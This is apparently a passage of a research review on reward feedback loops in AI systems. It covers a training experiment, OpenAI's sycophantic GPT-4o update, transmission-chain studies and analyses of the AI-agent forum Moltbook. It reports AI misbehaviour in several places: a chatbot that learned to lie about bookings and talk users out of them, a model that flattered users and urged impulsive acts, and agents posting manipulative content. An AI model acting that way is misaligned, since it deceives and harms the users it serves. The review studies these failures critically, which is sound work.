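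Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Removing invented numbers from a model's training posts could similarly teach it to mislead readers without using numbers.

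Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the problem, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores looked the same as before training. But the vulnerable users came with background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent, and real users may give weaker clues. The experiment also had no real users, so it could not measure how often people reward answers that harm them.

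### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that real users did reward, at least at first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

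The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Giving more weight to thumbs-up ratings can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one, just as changing the weights in a feed's ranking score can change which posts rank highest.

The thumbs ratings were one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about the cause than Han and colleagues' tests, which changed only the weight on hearts. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on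 short-term feedback.

OpenAI's release is stronger evidence about how such a model can reach the public. Before the release, a small-scale test suggested that users liked the new version, and the company's other evaluations looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

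## What spreads when machines write, read and vote

In the GPT-4o episode, people still read and rated the answers. Researchers have also studied systems in which models do almost all of the writing, reading and choosing. In the simplest of these, one model's output becomes the next one's input, with no audience, and the researchers look at what survives.

### Stories and pictures that models copy

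Psychologists study how people retell stories using transmission chains, in which each retelling is based on the previous one. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took stories from earlier studies of people and had ChatGPT summarise each one, then summarise its own summary, and so on. Like people, ChatGPT tended to keep details that were negative, threatening, about social relationships, consistent with gender stereotypes or contrary to the rules of biology. These details can therefore outlast others even when no person does the retelling. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that such details are common in the model's training data, so human taste probably still has an indirect influence.

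Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains in which models rephrased a text, continued it or took inspiration from it. They were looking for attractors. An attractor is a state that repeated copying moves content towards from many different starting points. To find one, they measured a property of the text, such as how positive it was, at the start and end of each chain, and fitted a straight line:

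value at the end = a × value at the start + b

position of the attractor = b / (1 − a)

strength of the attractor = 1 − a

Suppose positivity runs from 0 to 1, a is 0.2 and b is 0.56. The attractor is then at 0.7, with a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.58, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.74. Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors when the instructions left the model more freedom, and stronger ones for toxicity than for length.

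*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes a loop between two models. One model drew a picture from a description, the other described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from that description. After 100 rounds, 700 runs with varied starting prompts had settled on 12 main motifs, which the researchers called "visual elevator music". The motifs included stormy lighthouses and grand interiors.

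Nobody preferred the lighthouses to other pictures. Each run contained one picture at a time, so nothing competed with it, and the motif took over because of small changes at each step. The full Price equation separates such changes from selection:

change in the average trait = selection differential + average change during copying

The average in the last term gives more weight to items with more exposure. In a chain with a single item, the selection differential is zero and all the change comes from copying. If people only reposted pictures unaltered, the copying term would be zero and all the change would come from selection. Lighthouses could become common through either process, so counting them wouldn't show whether selection or copying was responsible.

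### Retraining on chosen outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a case with competition and perfect copying. A generator produces K outputs, someone picks one, and developers train the next version on many such picks. The chance of picking an output x is proportional to w(x) = exp(r(x)), where r(x) is a reward that represents how much the chooser likes x. If the new model learns the picks exactly, then

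new share of x = old share of x × average of [K·w(x) / (w(x) + w(x₁) + … + w(xₖ₋₁))]

The average is over the K − 1 rivals that x might face. Suppose 10% of a model's pictures show lighthouses, the chooser sees two pictures at a time, and a lighthouse beats any other picture 60% of the time. The bracket equals 1 when the rival is also a lighthouse and 1.2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.18. The share of lighthouses therefore rises to 11.8% after one round and passes 50% after 12.

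When K is large, the formula simplifies to

new share of x = old share of x × w(x) / mean w

The average of any trait then changes by Cov(w, trait) / mean w, which is the selection differential with w in place of exposure. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of w rises as long as outputs differ in reward. Eventually, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs among those the original could produce. El and Zou ran roughly one round of this process when they trained on the versions that won over a simulated audience.

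Fresh human data can prevent this loss of variety. In the example, if half of the training pictures in every round came from the original collection, where 10% are lighthouses, the share of lighthouses would settle at about 12%.

The title refers to human preferences, but the mathematics works for any chooser, including AI agents. The quantity r measures whatever makes the chooser pick, even if that is only impulse. The proof also assumes that r never changes, although people get tired of seeing the same kind of thing.

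### How Moltbook works

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum, has both competition and copying. It opened in late January 2026 for AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act online on their own. People are only supposed to watch. Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, says his own AI assistant wrote all the code, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

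The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program. An owner can describe the agent's personality in a file. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals, and the agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval from several hours to 30 minutes.

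On Moltbook, agents post in communities called submolts, comment, and vote posts up or down. Votes determine a post's score and add to its author's karma, and the feed can rank posts by score. But votes affect exposure only if agents read the ranked feed. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes instructions for an agent to fetch the 25 newest posts, comment on three, and upvote whatever it finds interesting. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes. Most posts never get ten upvotes, so this figure alone doesn't show that agents ignore the ranking, but together with the instructions it suggests that votes affect exposure less on Moltbook than likes and replies do on X.

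### Why upvotes lag behind comments

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), the largest study of the platform, covers 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents, from the platform's opening to 6 October 2026. As on human forums, a few posts get a large share of the comments, and interest in most posts fades within hours.

Copying can produce similar patterns, so this resemblance doesn't mean that agents judge posts as people do. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of agents that discovered a small public wiki in June 2026 and used it to help each other pass a timed test. A model in which agents simply copied what they could see reproduced the uneven distribution of agents across the wiki's pages. Agents that copy don't necessarily choose well what to copy.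 In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied each other more than human participants did, but the correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it scored was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two conventional search algorithms.

The clearest difference between Moltbook and Reddit is in the relationship between upvotes and comments:

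average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

On Reddit, upvotes rise roughly in proportion to comments (an exponent of about 1), so a post with ten times the comments gets about ten times the upvotes. On Moltbook, a post with ten times the comments gets only about six times the upvotes.

The researchers ruled out four explanations for the gap. Downvotes can't account for it, because they make up only 0.31% of votes. A post gets nearly all its upvotes and comments on its first day, so upvotes don't stop long before comments do. The gap persists among authors with similar karma. Arguments don't explain it either, because the gap was slightly larger in discussions where agents mostly agreed.

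These tests don't account for the fact that agents may comment on a post repeatedly but vote for it only once. Suppose ten agents write 10 comments on one post, and 60 agents write 100 comments on another. If every commenter is equally likely to vote, the second post gets six times the votes for ten times the comments, which gives an exponent of 0.78. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5% of threads with comments, a single agent other than the author wrote more than half of the comments. Reddit users can comment repeatedly too, so repeat comments would explain the difference only if they increase faster with the size of a discussion on Moltbook than on Reddit.

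### What agents do after a popular post

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, asked whether upvotes change agents' behaviour. For each of about 45,000 agents, they calculated the share of posts that came after the agent's most upvoted one. They conclude that agents post more after receiving many upvotes.

The data support this only for agents with high karma, and only weakly. About 60% of posts by the agents with the most karma came after their peak, compared with about 35% for agents in the middle of the karma ranking. The measure also doesn't account for time. An agent that posts once a day for 30 days and peaks on day 10 makes 67% of its posts afterwards without speeding up. Agents that keep posting also have more chances to collect karma, so high karma could be a result of continued posting rather than its cause.

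Feng and colleagues also measured how closely posts matched the personality in each agent's profile. For 71.0% of the 9,214 agents, posts matched less closely after the agent's most upvoted post, and the average similarity across all agents fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers interpret this as rewards pulling agents away from their stated personas.

But similarity also falls as agents spend time on the platform. In a separate analysis of agents active for at least a week, the average fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Cryptocurrency posts could have added to the decline. About 57% of all posts in the data were short pieces of code for a token scheme, including more than 356,000 on 9 February alone. If an agent's best post came on 3 February and it joined the scheme on 9 February, it would seem to abandon its persona, because the code doesn't resemble any persona.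 The study's stated criteria for the comparison don't exclude these posts.

It is also unclear how an upvote would affect an agent. Votes don't retrain the underlying model, and many agents remember little or nothing between sessions. An agent might look up its own karma or keep notes on what did well. Its owner might also notice a popular post and change the agent's instructions, in which case the human would be responding to the reward rather than the agent.

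### Posts that match the platform's suggestions

Moltbook's instructions suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today". Li searched 226,938 posts from the first two weeks for related phrases, including "helped my human", "need advice" and "being an AI". Only 2.46% matched, but they did much better than the rest:

| Average per post | Matching posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
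| Upvotes | 38.16 | 7.74 |
| Comments | 23.45 | 16.86 |

The matching posts therefore received about 11% of all upvotes. Li's rank test implies that a random matching post would get more upvotes than a random other post about 63% of the time, counting ties as half, so a few very popular posts can't explain the whole advantage.

Li did not control for other differences between the groups. More than half of the other posts contained promotional content, compared with 16.6% of the matching ones, so agents may have been avoiding advertisements instead of rewarding the suggested topics. Timing could also matter, because phrases about "my human" were more common in the early days, when posts were much more likely to get a response. They appeared in 17.2% of content before a shutdown on 31 January and 4.4% afterwards. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with any comment fell from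 90.1% to 32.0% after the heartbeat change on 5 February, when new posts outpaced the comments. Comparing non-promotional posts from the same day would be fairer.

A keyword also can't show that an agent was following a suggestion, because the model might have written about being an AI unprompted, or its owner might have asked it to.

### How many of the agents people controlled

The main objection to calling Moltbook a society of machines is that people ran much of it. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered at the time. 404 Media reported that an unprotected database let anyone post as any agent. Owners also had reasons to intervene. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the most central accounts in the network included one for a culture magazine and one that helped agents launch cryptocurrency tokens.

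Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms, because almost all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had just one agent each. Their result doesn't refute Wiz's finding, because one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had no description and still used the default picture.

Li tried to separate human from autonomous activity by timing. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should do so at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation:

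CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.4. Li counted authors below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Another 46,094 authors had posted too little to classify.

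The method probably overstates human influence. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time, with no human help, would have a CoV of about 0.7, in the unclear range. The shutdown caused a bigger problem. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have a CoV of about 1.5 after ten posts and be classified as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but does not mention removing the shutdown gap. From 7 to 10 February, after the platform had returned, 39.3% of authors were classified as autonomous. This is what one would expect if the gap had distorted the overall figure, but short windows can also make authors look more regular than they are.

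The gap also weakens Li's main check on the method. Moltbook reset every agent's access during the shutdown, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of authors who posted in the first six hours after the shutdown had irregular timing, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But the shutdown left a long gap in the record of any author who posted both before it and soon after it, which makes that author's timing look irregular. Li also contradicts the conclusion elsewhere in the paper, writing that heartbeat-driven agents returned before human operators did.

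Li also traced six topics that made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. However, Li could classify only four of the six originators by timing. If these four were drawn at random from all classifiable authors, there would be about a 50% chance that none was autonomous, so the result is only weak evidence that people started these topics. Other investigators did trace several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed.

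The objection rules out treating any single striking post as an agent's own idea, but it weakens findings about the whole platform less. De Marzo and colleagues argue that people could not have directed millions of interactions one by one, and the lag of upvotes behind comments lasted well beyond the launch. But ordinary scripts can produce huge volumes of activity without a person or a language model reading anything. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's early data, almost all on one day. De Marzo and colleagues removed posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of all stored comments, but activity from subtler scripts probably remains. Their results therefore describe a mixture of agents, people and scripts in unknown proportions.

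### Moltbook after the launch

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, whose founders joined Meta's AI research group. Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by then, but many never did anything. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and have since fallen by more than 90%. In early October, agents still published roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day.

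The platform's own rules affected what agents published. Around 1 March, the platform told agents in a new checklist not to post just because some time had passed, and the number of posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues credit a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community with an 83% fall in such posts. However, their figures imply that all posting there fell by about 80% at the same time, so the ban seems to have had less effect than the 83% figure suggests.

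### What an agent's upvote measures

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments in their Moltbook data had no upvotes. They conclude that votes carry no information about quality, partly because a post's length and links barely predict its votes. That is a poor test, since a long post isn't necessarily a good one. Their stronger evidence is that the ten accounts that published the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. Because agents almost never downvote, you can't tell from a low score whether they disliked a post or never saw it.

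Votes seem to follow attention. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that each additional comment on a science post went with 1.75% more upvotes, so 40 more went with about twice as many upvotes. Philosophical posts got 58% more upvotes than other posts with the same number of comments. This could reflect a taste for philosophy shared by the agents, which may also favour prose like their own, as machine rankers often do.

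It is harder to tell whether individual agents have lasting tastes. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tried to predict which new forums an agent would join. Recommending the most popular forums worked better than some methods that learn each user's preferences, and agents' descriptions of themselves didn't help. But the average agent had visited only about two forums, which gives any method little to learn from.

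An agent's upvote may also reflect its instructions more than the post. Moltbook had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, and around 1 March it made voting a step in the checklist. The new step made little difference in its first few days. The share of posts with upvotes went from 62.5% to 60.9%, and the share of comments with upvotes went from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that agents ignored the advice before the change, but most posts were already getting upvotes by then.

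None of these studies compared votes with a separate measure of a post's value. One possible measure is whether the post helps an agent do its job for its owner. Agents often ask each other for technical advice, so researchers could give similar agents the same problem, show some a highly upvoted answer and others an ignored one, and count how many in each group solve it.
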